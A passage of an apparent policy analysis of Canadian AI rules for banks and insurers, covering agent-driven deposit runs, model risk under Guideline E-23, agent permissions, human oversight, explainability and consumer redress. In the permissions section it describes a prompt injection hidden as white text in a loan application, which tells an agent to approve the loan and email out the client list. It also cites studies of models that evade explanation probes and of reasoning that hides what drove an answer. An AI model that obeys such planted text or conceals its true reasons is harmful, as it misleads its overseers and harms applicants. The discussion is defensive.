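|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.6 billion | 20% | $13.4 billion | 118% |
| 30% | $4.8 billion | 60% | $10.2 billion | 101% |
| 60% | $9.6 billion | 120% | $5.4 billion | 66% |

In the middle case, the bank still meets the 100% minimum because the withdrawn deposits no longer count as possible outflows. But if only $3 billion of its liquid assets are cash, it has to sell or borrow against $1.8 billion of bonds before the hour ends. The ratio measures whether a bank has enough liquid assets for a month, not whether it can turn them into cash within an hour. A hurried sale could also push down bond prices and set off the trading models described above.

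Several things would slow withdrawals. Companies need an account for payroll, loan contracts may require them to keep deposits with the lender, and many firms would insist that a person approve large transfers. Agents probably control only a small share of corporate deposits today. But depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in the United States asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023 (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). Agents would make such a run faster and could start it at night.

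Personal savings could move in a similar way. If AI agents investing for many retail clients all sell units of the same fund, the fund has to sell assets to pay those clients, and the last investors to sell get a worse price. This gives each agent a reason to sell early.

Fu and colleagues tested this incentive with a simulated bank and 15 AI depositors, who chose over twelve rounds whether to stay or withdraw. The bank paid withdrawals first from cash, then by selling assets at a discount. It could have survived if enough depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of episodes, including every episode with four of the seven models tested. When depositors could form coalitions and commit to staying, the failure rate dropped to 26%. Commitments worked best when many depositors made them early, before withdrawals gave other depositors a reason to withdraw.

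The 77% is not a forecast for real banks, because the researchers chose the bank's finances so that either outcome was possible, and all the depositors in an episode used the same model. A real bank could also borrow from the central bank. The coalition result is more useful because banks already have a rough equivalent in deposits that require notice before withdrawal. A bank could offer better rates on these deposits to companies that use treasury agents.

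Runs can also spread between banks. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated AI depositors and found that withdrawals were faster and more likely when depositors had more connections to one another. Distress spread more strongly between banks that shared depositors, even if the bank it spread to was healthier. A treasury agent with accounts at five banks would connect those banks in this way.

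### The proposed controls and where they fail

Most of the final report's actions on AI-driven volatility would help a firm contain its own errors. They offer less protection when many firms make the same move, and one of the actions could make matters worse.

A dynamic risk limit shrinks as markets become more volatile. Suppose a firm limits its holdings so that a typical day's price move costs at most $1 million. If prices usually move 1% a day, it can hold $100 million of shares. If daily moves double to 2%, it has to sell $50 million, probably while prices are falling. Twenty such firms would sell $1 billion, which would make each firm safer but deepen the fall. Limits that adjust more slowly would reduce this effect, though a firm that waited while its competitors sold would lose more.

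Circuit breakers automatically pause trading after an abnormal move. A pause gives people time to check whether a rumour is true. But traders who expect a pause may rush to sell before it starts, and agents that read the same news during it may all place the same orders when trading resumes. Exchanges and securities regulators control the breakers for whole markets, so a bank can design them only for its own systems. A bank has no good equivalent for deposits, because if it stopped paying withdrawals, many customers would take this as proof that the rumour was true.

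A kill switch shuts down an AI system instantly. It works best when one firm has one faulty model and notices quickly. The firm still owns whatever the model bought, possibly without the trades meant to offset the risk, so a proper test of the switch should cover who takes over those positions. If several firms that normally quote prices switch off their models in the same minute, other traders may find no buyers. A bank also has no kill switch for a customer's own agent.

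The final report also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which would stop some errors but is too slow for most trading. Workshop participants suggested having one agent oversee another built on a different model. This check is less independent than it appears if capable models from different companies tend to make related mistakes, as Ross and colleagues found.

Leading indicators, such as changes in order flow, spreads, or the value and speed of transactions, are meant to give firms time to respond. In the middle case of the deposit example, money leaves at $80 million a minute, so an alarm set at $500 million would sound after about six minutes. The remaining 54 minutes could be enough to borrow against bonds if the bank had arranged the loan beforehand, but the alarm would be of little use if the bank had to call a committee first.

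Firms are also supposed to monitor their models for correlated behaviour. A bank can compare its own models but cannot see its competitors'. An exchange or regulator with data from many firms could do this better, and Ross and colleagues call for audits of correlation across populations of models. These audits would need to test how models respond to false news as well as normal conditions, since models that behave differently on a calm day may react identically to the same shock.

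In-house trading models would reduce one source of correlation between firms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the variance in a model's remainder comes from its underlying AI model, 30% from conditions that all traders share, and 40% from factors specific to the firm. In the framework of Ross and colleagues, two firms then have a correlation of 0.6 if they use the same underlying model and 0.3 if they use different ones. The participants who trusted proprietary models were probably half right, because separately built models still learn from the same price history and process the same news. Smaller firms may not be able to afford a good model of their own.

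Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are more pessimistic about monitoring. In their mathematical model, monitoring or intervening while the agents are running cannot lower the chance of an irreversible system-wide event. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single foundation model, a general-purpose model on which firms build their own agents. The result assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This may be true of a trade completed in milliseconds, but a bank can often hold a large payment for ten minutes. Limiting shared dependence would also help less if models from different suppliers behave alike.

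Stress tests that assume market liquidity disappears depend least on predicting what AI will do. A firm that cannot find buyers loses the same amount whatever drove them away. A realistic test would also assume that the firm's lenders and competitors are in trouble at the same time. It should cover deposits too. None of the final report's actions mentions them, although OSFI and its partners warn elsewhere in the report that treasury agents could destabilise bank balance sheets. A bank could fill this gap with an hourly test of whether its cash and pre-arranged borrowing would cover a sudden withdrawal by agents.

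### Traders outside the regulated system

Controls at banks would not cover every firm whose models could move the market. Workshop participants worried that unregulated firms could adopt complex AI tools faster than regulated institutions and with weaker risk management. The interim report therefore included the idea of extending regulation to these firms where their use of AI could amplify systemic risk.

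The final report's actions do not include the idea, although the report still describes these participants as a threat to resilience. OSFI and its partners do not explain the omission, though OSFI could not have acted without the provinces. The provincial and territorial securities regulators share the concern. They warned in their 2025 report on systemic risk that heavy reliance on a few AI models could harm liquidity and increase volatility, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*.

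Much trading takes place outside the institutions that OSFI supervises. Hedge funds, for example, buy over 40% of Canadian government bonds at auction and account for about a quarter of trading between bond dealers and their clients, according to the Bank of Canada. The figures do not include how many of these funds use AI. But banks count government bonds among their safest liquid assets, so heavy selling by hedge funds could lower the price a bank gets if it needs to sell bonds during a deposit run.

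International guidance does little to fill this gap. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed 12 sound practices for AI in June 2026. They cover governance, managing AI systems over their lifetime, cyber risk and third-party risk, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported the final version in October. The Board's decisions are not binding, and the practices are addressed to individual firms, which cannot measure how closely their models' trades match those of a hedge fund.

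## Guardrails: controls on data, models and AI agents

The Guardrails part of AGILE covers controls that a bank or insurer can apply without information about its competitors' models. OSFI and its partners recommend that firms test their basic controls often, audit them regularly, and keep their control frameworks up to date as they use more AI. Firms should also set quality standards for the data behind their models, including external data and synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records. People should oversee material decisions, and the firm should be accountable for everything its AI systems produce.

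A bank could claim that it already does all this. The final report calls for human oversight, for example, only "where possible and appropriate". Guideline E-23, in force from 1 May 2027, is more specific about models, and the July 2026 bulletin is more specific about AI agents.

A hypothetical example helps show what these controls would change. A mid-sized bank wants an AI agent to assess applications for small-business loans of up to $250,000. The agent reads the applicant's financial statements, orders a credit report, and runs the bank's model to estimate the probability of default. It then writes a memo recommending approval or refusal, and a credit officer decides.

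The Financial Stability Board (FSB) described a similar tool already in use in its June 2026 consultation on AI practices. A medium-sized commercial bank used generative AI to prepare preliminary credit proposals for small businesses, which cut the time from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool matched manual reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud in all test cases. Its accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%", which could be a problem. At 80% accuracy per figure, an agent reading a loan file with 20 figures would get about four wrong and have about a 1% chance of making no errors. At 99% accuracy, that chance rises to 82%.

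### What counts as a model

In OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, a model is anything that applies assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, to input data to produce results. This covers a spreadsheet that estimates insurance claims as well as a large language model. Industry groups thought the definition was too broad, but Munipalle explained in the guideline's covering letter that OSFI had kept it broad on purpose. The 2017 version applied only to deposit-taking institutions. The new version also covers insurers, though not pension plans.

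The loan agent contains at least two models, the bank's default model and a supplier's language model. E-23 doesn't make clear whether an agent counts as one model or several. The bank should probably register the whole agent as well as each model, because two sound models can fail in combination. If the language model reports sales in thousands and the default model expects dollars, a healthy business will appear to have almost no sales.

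Every model an institution identifies needs a basic record with six items, including its owner, developer and risk rating. If the risk is more than negligible, the model also goes into a central inventory with eleven more items, such as its approved uses, known limitations, data sources, dependencies and next review date. For the loan agent, the approved use might be "recommendations on loans up to $250,000 to businesses at least two years old". If a branch used the agent for a loan to a new restaurant, the inventory would show that nobody had approved this use.

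The risk rating determines how much scrutiny a model gets. OSFI expects institutions to consider the size of the portfolio, the complexity of the model, its autonomy, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. The rating should reflect inherent risk, before controls reduce it, so the bank can't give the loan agent a low rating just because a credit officer checks its work. But an agent that only recommends is less autonomous than one that approves loans, so the bank could still lower the rating because of the officer's role, and OSFI gives no rule for how much.

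Industry groups also asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT. OSFI left this to the institutions' judgement. A bank would have to rate the use as well as the software, because summarising a loan applicant's accounts could affect a $250,000 lending decision, while summarising a staff newsletter carries little risk.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, applies its model risk principles only to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. OCC (2026) gives examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI, in which controls depend on the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank delegates to the system. A simple agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Canadian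 banks could use the same approach when they rate agents under E-23, since OSFI lists both complexity and autonomy without ranking them.

### From design to retirement

E-23 covers every stage of a model's life: design, review, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. The stages need not follow a fixed order, and approvals can occur at several points.

Design starts with the purpose of the model and the data it will learn from. OSFI expects data to be accurate, representative, traceable, up to date and compliant with privacy and other rules. Representative data is hard to get for loans because a bank knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. A default model trained only on approved borrowers may therefore misjudge the kinds of business that the bank used to reject.

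Outside data can have similar gaps. A data company might estimate a shop's sales from card payments, which would make a business that takes mostly cash look weaker than it is. E-23 requires controls on the quality of such proxy data and synthetic data, and a record of where both came from. Synthetic data could help the bank test how the agent handles rare cases. But if the bank has records of only 40 failed bakeries and generates 4,000 more from them, it still knows about only 40 real failures. A model trained on the larger set could seem far more reliable than it is.

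At the security workshop, participants observed that AI projects widen the group of people who "need to know" sensitive information. OSFI and its co-hosts suggested separating business staff's access to data from AI developers' access. For example, a credit officer has to see an applicant's name, but a developer testing a model that predicts loan defaults usually doesn't.

Before the bank uses the agent, people independent of its developers have to review it. They could run it on several hundred past applications that the developers never used, including poor scans, accounts in French and statements with missing pages. They would compare the figures it extracted with the originals, and its recommendations with what happened to the loans. The approver can accept known weaknesses if there are safeguards. For example, if the agent reads handwritten accounts badly, the bank could approve it only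 for typed documents.

At deployment, the bank checks that the agent works the same way in its live systems. After that, the bank should monitor the agent to detect when it stops working well. Loans may take a year or more to go bad, so the bank could learn of problems sooner by tracking how often officers correct the extracted figures, or whether the approval rate suddenly changes in one industry.

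When an institution retires a model, OSFI expects it to keep the model and its documentation for a time as a benchmark or fallback. The bank can do this with its own loan-default model. It usually can't keep a copy of a supplier's language model, so its fallback would be credit officers who still know how to assess an application by hand.

Many of these expectations let each institution set its own numbers. Industry groups asked how often to review models, how closely live data should match development data, and how far back to trace data. Each time, OSFI declined to set a standard and referred them to the risk rating. This suits a sector that includes both small insurers and the largest banks. But one bank could review a loan agent monthly while another reviewed the same agent every two years, and both could argue that they comply.

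### Models the bank did not build

The loan agent depends on a language model that the bank can neither inspect nor fully control. Some institutions asked for a grace period to validate a supplier's update after it went live. According to Munipalle, OSFI refused, although institutions may have an exceptions policy that allows limited, specific uses before validation is complete. OSFI also made no allowance for suppliers that won't share documentation.

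The refusal makes sense because a bad update harms a customer whether the bank or its supplier wrote it. But it puts the bank in a difficult position if the supplier changes the model without notice. The bank could ask for a fixed version and a warning before that version expires, and rerun the same test applications on each new version. If the results got worse, it could send every application to an officer without a recommendation until the bank found the cause. A small bank may have little power to negotiate such terms, a problem AGILE addresses through common standards for suppliers.

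Models that keep learning are always changing, so institutions have to decide for themselves when a change is large enough to require a new review. A bank could base this decision on outcomes, for example by reviewing the model again if it would now decide more than 3% of the test applications differently.

By testing a supplier's model, the bank can learn how it behaves on the test cases, but not everything it might do with an unusual document. Access to the model's internal workings might not help much either. Participants at the security workshop said that even fully open-source models are often black boxes, with billions of parameters that are extremely hard to interpret.

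### Permissions for the loan agent

E-23 is mainly about whether a model's results are good enough for their purpose. An agent also takes actions, and most of the controls on those actions are in the July bulletin. OSFI suggests that institutions give each agent its own identity, much as they give each employee a login. If the loan agent used the credit officer's login, the records would show the officer opening files she had never seen, and nobody could tell her actions from the agent's.

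Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The loan agent can read applications and write memos, but it can't send money or change a customer's address. Short-lived credentials limit how long that access lasts. When an application arrives, the agent could receive a pass that opens only that file and expires after 15 minutes. A thief who stole the pass could read one applicant's file until it expired, while a stolen permanent password could expose every file in the bank.

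The bank can also list the tools the agent may use and block the rest. This helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. An applicant might put a line of white text in a financial statement telling the agent to approve the loan and email the bank's client list to an outside address. If the agent had no email tool and could open only one file, it couldn't send the list. It could still write a favourable memo, because writing memos is its job and access controls do little to improve its judgement.

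An approval checkpoint stops the agent from taking a high-impact action until a person approves it. In the example, the checkpoint comes before the bank offers or refuses a loan. OSFI also suggests treating AI output as an input to a decision and recording how it informed the outcome. The officer would write down what she relied on and why.

Finally, the bank should log what the agent does and review the logs. An agent's logs have to include the documents, instructions and model version used in each case, because running the agent again may not produce the same result. OSFI and its co-hosts reported after the financial stability workshop that replicating an agent's decision pathways is "virtually impossible". Detailed logs also create a risk because they contain applicants' financial data, and the July bulletin lists logs among the places where data can leak.

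The final report, published four months earlier, already contained some of these controls, mostly outside the Guardrails part.

| Control in the July bulletin | In the final report? |
|---|---|
| Limits on autonomy | Yes, under Awareness |
| A unique identity for each agent | Yes, under Innovation |
| Least privilege | Yes, under Innovation, for computer systems in general |
| Short-lived credentials | No |
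| A list of permitted tools | No |
| Approval checkpoints | Yes, under Awareness for high-impact actions in markets; Guardrails has human oversight of material decisions |
| Logging and review | Partly, as a reason for giving agents an identity |
| AI output as an input to a decision | No |

If a bank gave each part of AGILE to a different team, the loan agent's permissions could easily fall to the innovation team, which would also be under pressure to launch the agent. One team should probably be responsible for all the controls on an agent.

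In the interim report, OSFI and its co-hosts included a workshop suggestion that an overseeing agent should run on a different model from the agent it checks. The suggestion does not appear in the final report or the July bulletin. At the bank, a second agent could compare each memo with the applicant's documents. Suppose the loan agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 applications. A checking agent that misses 20% of these mistakes would leave 10, while one that misses 60% because both models misread the same kinds of document would leave 30.

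The findings of Ross and colleagues make the second case a real possibility. Using a different model is still a sensible precaution, but ordinary software can check for some errors more independently. For example, a short program can verify that assets equal liabilities plus equity, or that this year's opening cash matches last year's closing balance.

All these permissions also need testing. Staff could ask the agent to open another customer's file and confirm that the system refuses. Auditors would then check that someone ran the tests and fixed any failures. The final report's advice on "fundamentals" implies this kind of routine work, which requires no advanced AI expertise.

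### Who answers for an error

E-23 assigns roles for each model, though institutions can combine some of them. An institution could divide the work for the loan agent as follows.

| Stage | What the bank checks | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, loan limit, quality of training and test data | Model owner and developer |
| Review | Results on past applications, including difficult documents | Independent reviewer |
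| Approval | Risk rating, known weaknesses, safeguards | Model approver |
| Deployment | Permissions, credentials, links between systems | Model owner and technology staff |
| Each application | Key figures, memo, reasons for the decision | Credit officer |
| Monitoring | Corrections, approval rates, defaults, supplier updates | Model owner |

Suppose the agent reads a blurred scan and records annual sales of $840,000 instead of $480,000. The estimated probability of default falls from 7% to 3%, the officer approves the loan, and the business fails. The log includes the scan, the wrong figure and the officer's notes, so the bank can work out where the controls failed. If nobody tested the agent on blurred scans, the fault lies largely with the review. If the reviewer reported the weakness and the approver accepted it without a safeguard, the approver should be held responsible for that decision.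 If the scan was on the officer's screen and she never looked at it, she shares the blame. If she had 40 applications to finish that day, the manager who set her workload shares it too.

OSFI holds institutions accountable for the models they use, including those they buy. A bank might recover some money from the supplier under its contract, but it remains responsible for the model.

The opposite error is harder to find. If the agent understates a healthy company's sales and the officer refuses the loan, there will be no default to reveal the mistake. Applicants may complain, but many won't know a mistake was made. The bank could look for these errors by having experienced officers reassess a random sample of refusals from scratch, without the agent's memo.

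### How well people catch AI errors

The final report and both of OSFI's 2026 bulletins rely on human oversight for important decisions. The FSB, however, lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead even specialists doing a familiar task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

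A credit officer can check a sales figure against a document, but a radiologist has no similar way to check a suspicious shadow, so the bank's officers may not do as badly as the radiologists did. Still, the bank has no reason to assume that they would catch nearly all of the agent's mistakes, particularly after months in which it was usually right.

Imperfect oversight can still be worthwhile. In the example with 50 serious mistakes in 1,000 applications, officers who caught 45% would leave about 28 uncorrected. If officers working without the agent made 80 such mistakes, the bank and its customers would be better off with the agent, as long as the officers did not also overturn many good recommendations. The fair comparison is with the process the agent replaced, which few banks have measured carefully.

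A bank can measure how reliably its officers catch mistakes by planting known errors in test files and counting how many they find. If they find 60 of 100, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the estimate is precise enough to be useful. The rate at which officers overrule the agent is less informative, because a rate near zero could mean that the agent is excellent or that officers approve everything.

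The bank could also ask officers to record their own view of an application before they see the recommendation. This would reduce automation bias but take up some of the time the agent saves, so the bank might reserve it for larger loans and a random sample of smaller ones. OSFI recommends neither method, but both would let a supervisor examine the bank's human oversight.

### What explanations can show

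Explanations are supposed to help the officer notice a bad recommendation and help reviewers find bias. E-23 lets institutions decide how much explainability a model needs, depending on its purpose, autonomy and effect on customers, and it prohibits no type of model, as OSFI notes in its backgrounder. These requirements are less demanding than those described in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026), which said banks and insurers had under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions.

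To explain a result from the loan agent's model for predicting default, the bank can use a method such as SHAP, which estimates how much each factor raised or lowered the result. If the average applicant has a 4% probability of default and this one has 9%, SHAP might attribute 3 points of the difference to late payments and 2 points to low cash reserves. The officer can then check whether the payments really were late. But the numbers describe only the model's calculation. They don't establish that late payments cause businesses to fail, or that paying one bill sooner would make this applicant less likely to default.

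Explanation methods can also mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race or gender but produced harmless-looking explanations under two popular methods. One of their tests used German credit data. The models detected the artificial data points that the methods use to probe a model, and behaved fairly on those. A bank is unlikely to deceive its own reviewers this way, and they can examine the code of an in-house model. They have less protection against a supplier whose model they can't open.

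The agent's memo, the other kind of explanation, is easier to read but weaker as evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but a memo that cites weak cash flow still doesn't prove that cash flow drove the recommendation. The owner's name or neighbourhood could have influenced the recommendation without appearing in the memo.

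The bank can test for this without understanding the model's internal workings. It could take 1,000 past applications, change only the owner's name or postal code, and run them again. If the recommendations change more often than when the bank reruns the unchanged files, the name or postal code is improperly influencing them, even if the memos give other reasons. The test covers only the details that the bank thinks to change, so it could miss a subtler proxy such as the applicant's writing style.

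The bank could also give the language model less to decide. The model could extract the figures and draft the memo, while a simple scoring formula produced the recommendation. Staff could then reproduce every score by hand and explain exactly why an application was refused. The formula might predict defaults less accurately than a more complex model, and it would still depend on the figures that the language model extracts. For loans of this size, the bank could test both versions on its past applications to measure the difference in accuracy.

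## Guardrails: disclosure, explanation and redress for consumers

A customer who is refused a loan does not see the bank's internal controls on models and agents. The rest of the Guardrails part covers what the bank should tell her and how she can challenge the decision.

In the final report, OSFI and its partners describe several harms to consumers besides fraud. Many people may not know when AI is involved or how it reaches a decision, and agentic AI makes decisions harder to explain. Biased or incomplete data can produce unfair outcomes. Alternative data, such as rent payments or shopping habits, can create "hidden proxies" for personal traits and expose people to profiling. AI could also widen the gap between people who are comfortable with digital services and those who are not. The groups most at risk include newcomers, Indigenous communities, older people, people with disabilities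 and people with low incomes.

Fixing one of these harms can worsen another. A newcomer with no Canadian credit history may get a loan only if the lender looks at her rent payments and bank transactions, but those records can also reveal her ethnic origin. Better Markets (2026), a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the FSB that it also hoped alternative data would widen access to credit, but warned that instant AI approval makes it easy to give unaffordable loans to the people least able to absorb them. So a higher approval rate for newcomers would not prove they were better off.

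### How a neutral variable becomes a proxy

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past car loans, 8,000 to people in ethnic group A and 2,000 to people in group B. The lender never asks about ethnicity, but it can see who regularly sends money abroad. Suppose 5% of group A and 60% of group B do so.

| | Send money abroad | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 people, 16 defaults (4%) | 7,600 people, 304 defaults (4%) |
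| Group B | 1,200 people, 96 defaults (8%) | 800 people, 64 defaults (8%) |
| Everyone | 1,600 people, 112 defaults (7%) | 8,400 people, 368 defaults (4.4%) |

Within each group, people who send money abroad default exactly as often as people who don't. But the lender's model learns only from the bottom row, so it predicts more defaults among people who send money abroad. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 5%, it will turn away 60% of similar applicants from group B and 5% from group A. Of every 1,200 group B applicants it refuses, 1,104 would have repaid.

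Deleting ethnicity from the data would not help, because the lender never had it. Better data might help. If group B defaults more often only because its members have spent less time in their current jobs, the transfers would not improve the predictions of a model that includes job tenure. The lender would still refuse more of group B, but for a reason that affects repayment.

In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a US$2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, in a case involving a similar variable. Her office alleged that the company's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A settlement is not a court finding, but the allegation shows how an ordinary-looking statistic about a college can carry information about race.

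Lenders may not notice such effects. According to Better Markets, examiners found disparities in AI-scored outcomes at US credit card and auto lenders that had no systems that could detect them. The group wants regulators to require bias testing for consumer-facing AI. AGILE's only action on bias testing concerns contracts with critical suppliers, so it does not clearly cover a credit model that a bank builds itself. The final report cites no case of AI bias at a Canadian lender, which leaves the size of the problem in Canada unknown.

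Insurers face the same difficulty, since a postal code can both help predict car accidents and indicate ethnicity. Half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers in the European Union use AI, according to figures from the EU's insurance authority that Norwood (2026) presented.

### The fourth workshop and inclusion by design

FCAC and GRI held a workshop on consumer harm on 13 November 2025. The participants, some from abroad, included academics, staff from federal and provincial supervisory bodies, and representatives of banks, technology companies, law firms and consumer groups, according to Lexpert's *Workshop highlights inclusion by design as a way to protect financial consumers*.

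The workshop produced three principles. The first, inclusion by design, is that institutions consider consumers' interests from the start when developing an AI tool. The second, innovation and resilience, is that an innovative and resilient financial sector generally benefits consumers. The third is AI literacy for consumers. FCAC's summary gives no poll results and does not show how far the banks and the consumer groups agreed.

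The second principle is more an economic claim than a safeguard, and it has exceptions. If a bank used a model to identify customers who rarely compare offers, it could charge them more, which would be innovative and profitable but bad for them. The federal government has named "inappropriate surveillance pricing" among the unfair practices its new privacy bill should address, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

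Inclusion by design is more useful, though its meaning shifts. In the final report's glossary, it requires systems that "ensure equitable access and outcomes for diverse populations", a much higher standard than considering consumers' interests. OSFI and its partners do not say whether equitable outcomes means approving the same share of each group or applying the same risk limit to everyone. In the car loan example, the groups default at different rates, so a bank that applied one limit would usually approve different shares.

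A bank could apply the principle before launch by running its model on past applications from people who had been in Canada for less than two years. If the model refused many applicants who went on to repay, the bank could look for the variable responsible. It could also check that blind customers can complete the application and that people without smartphones have another way to apply.

FCAC's commissioner, Shereen Benzvy Miller, has applied similar thinking to products without AI. In Investment Executive's *Regulators talk remediation, fee transparency and ‘consumer-centric’ product design*, she gave the example of a variable-rate mortgage with fixed payments. If rates rise far enough, the whole payment goes to interest, so a bank should plan for that when it designs the mortgage.

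### Notice, tiered disclosure and opting out

A hypothetical loan application shows how the remaining remedies would work. The applicant moved to Canada three years ago, sends money to her parents every month, and wants to borrow $15,000 for a car. The lender's model estimates a 7% chance that she will default, and the lender refuses her because its limit is 5%.

Under Guardrails, the lender should tell the applicant clearly when she is dealing with AI. This is simple for a chatbot but harder for a score that a credit officer reads before deciding. OSFI and its partners mention credit decisions under Learning, but they recommend telling clients about AI only "when appropriate and possible". A lender could conclude that it doesn't have to disclose a model that only advises its staff.

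Tiered disclosure would let loan applicants choose how much to read. The first tier might be two sentences on the application screen, stating that a computer model will score them and that it uses their bank transactions. The second tier could list each type of data and explain how to correct mistakes, and the third could describe how the lender tested the model. Most applicants will probably read only the first tier, so it should include whatever they can act on. If the lender mentioned bank transactions only in the third tier, few applicants would learn about their use in time to object.

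Firms have a reason to keep these notices vague. In 13 experiments published in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced other people's trust in the user. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use. A bank that discloses may therefore lose some goodwill to a competitor that stays silent, at least until the competitor's use is exposed. Voluntary advice doesn't remove that disadvantage, but a disclosure rule for all firms would.

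The opt-out is subject to more conditions than any other remedy. Firms should offer "meaningful opportunities to opt out" where possible, without limiting access to products. The car-loan lender could let a credit officer assess the application without the model's score. But the applicant could not use this option in practice if the officer needed five days and the dealer would hold the car for only two. A higher interest rate for manual assessment would have a similar effect.

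It also matters when people can opt out. If they can do so after a refusal, loan officers will mostly see applicants whom the model rated as risky, and the lender may tighten its manual standards in response. If they have to choose beforehand, they won't know whether the model would have helped them. Some systems, such as fraud monitoring, allow no real opt-out, because a customer who left would put her own account at risk. OSFI and its partners recommend that disclosures explain "the limits of opting out", but they don't set those limits.

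CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued in a response to British regulators that opting out of AI is unlikely to be meaningful in the long term. The argument serves its members, who sell AI, but it is plausible. Once a bank has dismissed most of its credit officers, maintaining a manual alternative becomes expensive. A right to have a person review the AI's decision would require fewer officers, because only some applicants would use it.

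### Explanation and redress

A letter that says "you did not meet our criteria" gives the applicant nothing to check. A better letter would name the main factors that raised her estimated risk, such as regular transfers abroad and a short credit history. She could then point out that her husband made the transfers from a joint account, or that they ended last year.

AGILE recommends explanations of material decisions "to the extent technically feasible". This could mean that a bank should choose a model it can explain, or that it can choose any model and then explain whatever it can. Under the second, narrower reading, banks would have to explain the least about decisions made with the most opaque models.

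Secrecy can also keep consumers from getting an explanation. Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023) examined the United States, Britain, the EU and Australia and found that financial firms often rely on corporate secrecy and proprietary rights over their AI models. A supplier could refuse to let a bank disclose how its score works, even if an explanation would be easy to produce. The bank could prevent this with a contract that requires the supplier to give reasons for each score.

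The applicant would not learn from even an accurate explanation that the transfers also counted against 60% of her ethnic group, because she sees only her own decision. Only the lender or a regulator can compare thousands of decisions. Individual explanations are therefore good for catching wrong data but poor for catching proxies for traits such as ethnicity, which require the kind of testing that Better Markets wants.

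Under the redress action, which is not qualified by "where possible", firms should provide clear avenues for timely redress when AI has a negative and "seemingly unfair" effect on a consumer. But OSFI and its partners do not define "timely" or say who judges what seems unfair. For a refused loan, the natural remedy is a new decision by someone with authority to overrule the model. If the review finds that the transfers were a proxy, the lender should also reopen the other applications it refused for the same reason, most of which will have led to no complaint.

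AGILE's short- to medium-term list includes disclosure, explanations and inclusion by design. Neither that list nor the immediate one includes redress or opting out.

### What Canadian law already requires

Canada has no overarching federal statute on AI. Dentons' *Navigating Canada's Emerging AI Landscape* (2025) describes the rules financial firms work with as a patchwork of guidance and regulation. Some of AGILE's consumer proposals are already law in part of the country, though.

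The Bank Act sets out a complaints procedure for bank customers. Its current consumer protection framework took effect in mid-2022, as FCAC's *2023-24 Annual Report* notes. A bank has 56 days to deal with a complaint, and the customer can then go to an external ombudsman, whose recommendations do not bind the bank. The procedure is the same whether a person or a model made the decision, but it gives customers no right to an explanation of how a model scored them. Parliament amended the Act again through Bill C-15, which received royal assent on 26 March 2026. The changes listed in BLG's *Federal Financial Institutions Legislative and Regulatory Reporter* (2026) include express consent before a bank activates certain account features and new policies against fraud, but none concerns AI decisions.

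The Canadian Human Rights Act already prohibits banks from discriminating on grounds such as race, ethnic origin and disability. A practice can break the law through its effects even if nobody intended them. But to prove discrimination, the car loan applicant would need evidence of a pattern that she cannot see.

The federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), lets consumers see the personal information a bank holds about them and correct errors. It also bars a bank from making a loan conditional on the borrower's consent to uses of their data that the loan does not require. PIPEDA has no specific rules on automated decisions.

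*A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA* (Gittens, Poirier and colleagues, 2026) explains that Quebec's private-sector privacy law applies to anyone "carrying on an enterprise in Quebec". Since September 2023, a firm that uses personal information to make a fully automated decision about someone has had to tell that person so, no later than when it announces the decision. On request, the firm must give the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person must also have a chance to present their case to an employee who can review it. These rules cover credit unions and insurers in Quebec, but it is less certain whether they apply to banks, because PIPEDA covers banks across the country.

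The word "entirely" limits the Quebec rule considerably. If a credit officer looks at the score and makes the final decision, the rule may not apply, even if she follows the model nearly every time. A lender that adds human oversight, as AGILE recommends, could therefore avoid the duty to explain its decisions.

Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, published a draft guideline on AI in July 2025 for the insurers, financial co-operatives and trust companies it supervises, but not for banks. The draft covers the fair treatment of customers as well as model management, so it goes further into consumer protection than OSFI's E-23.

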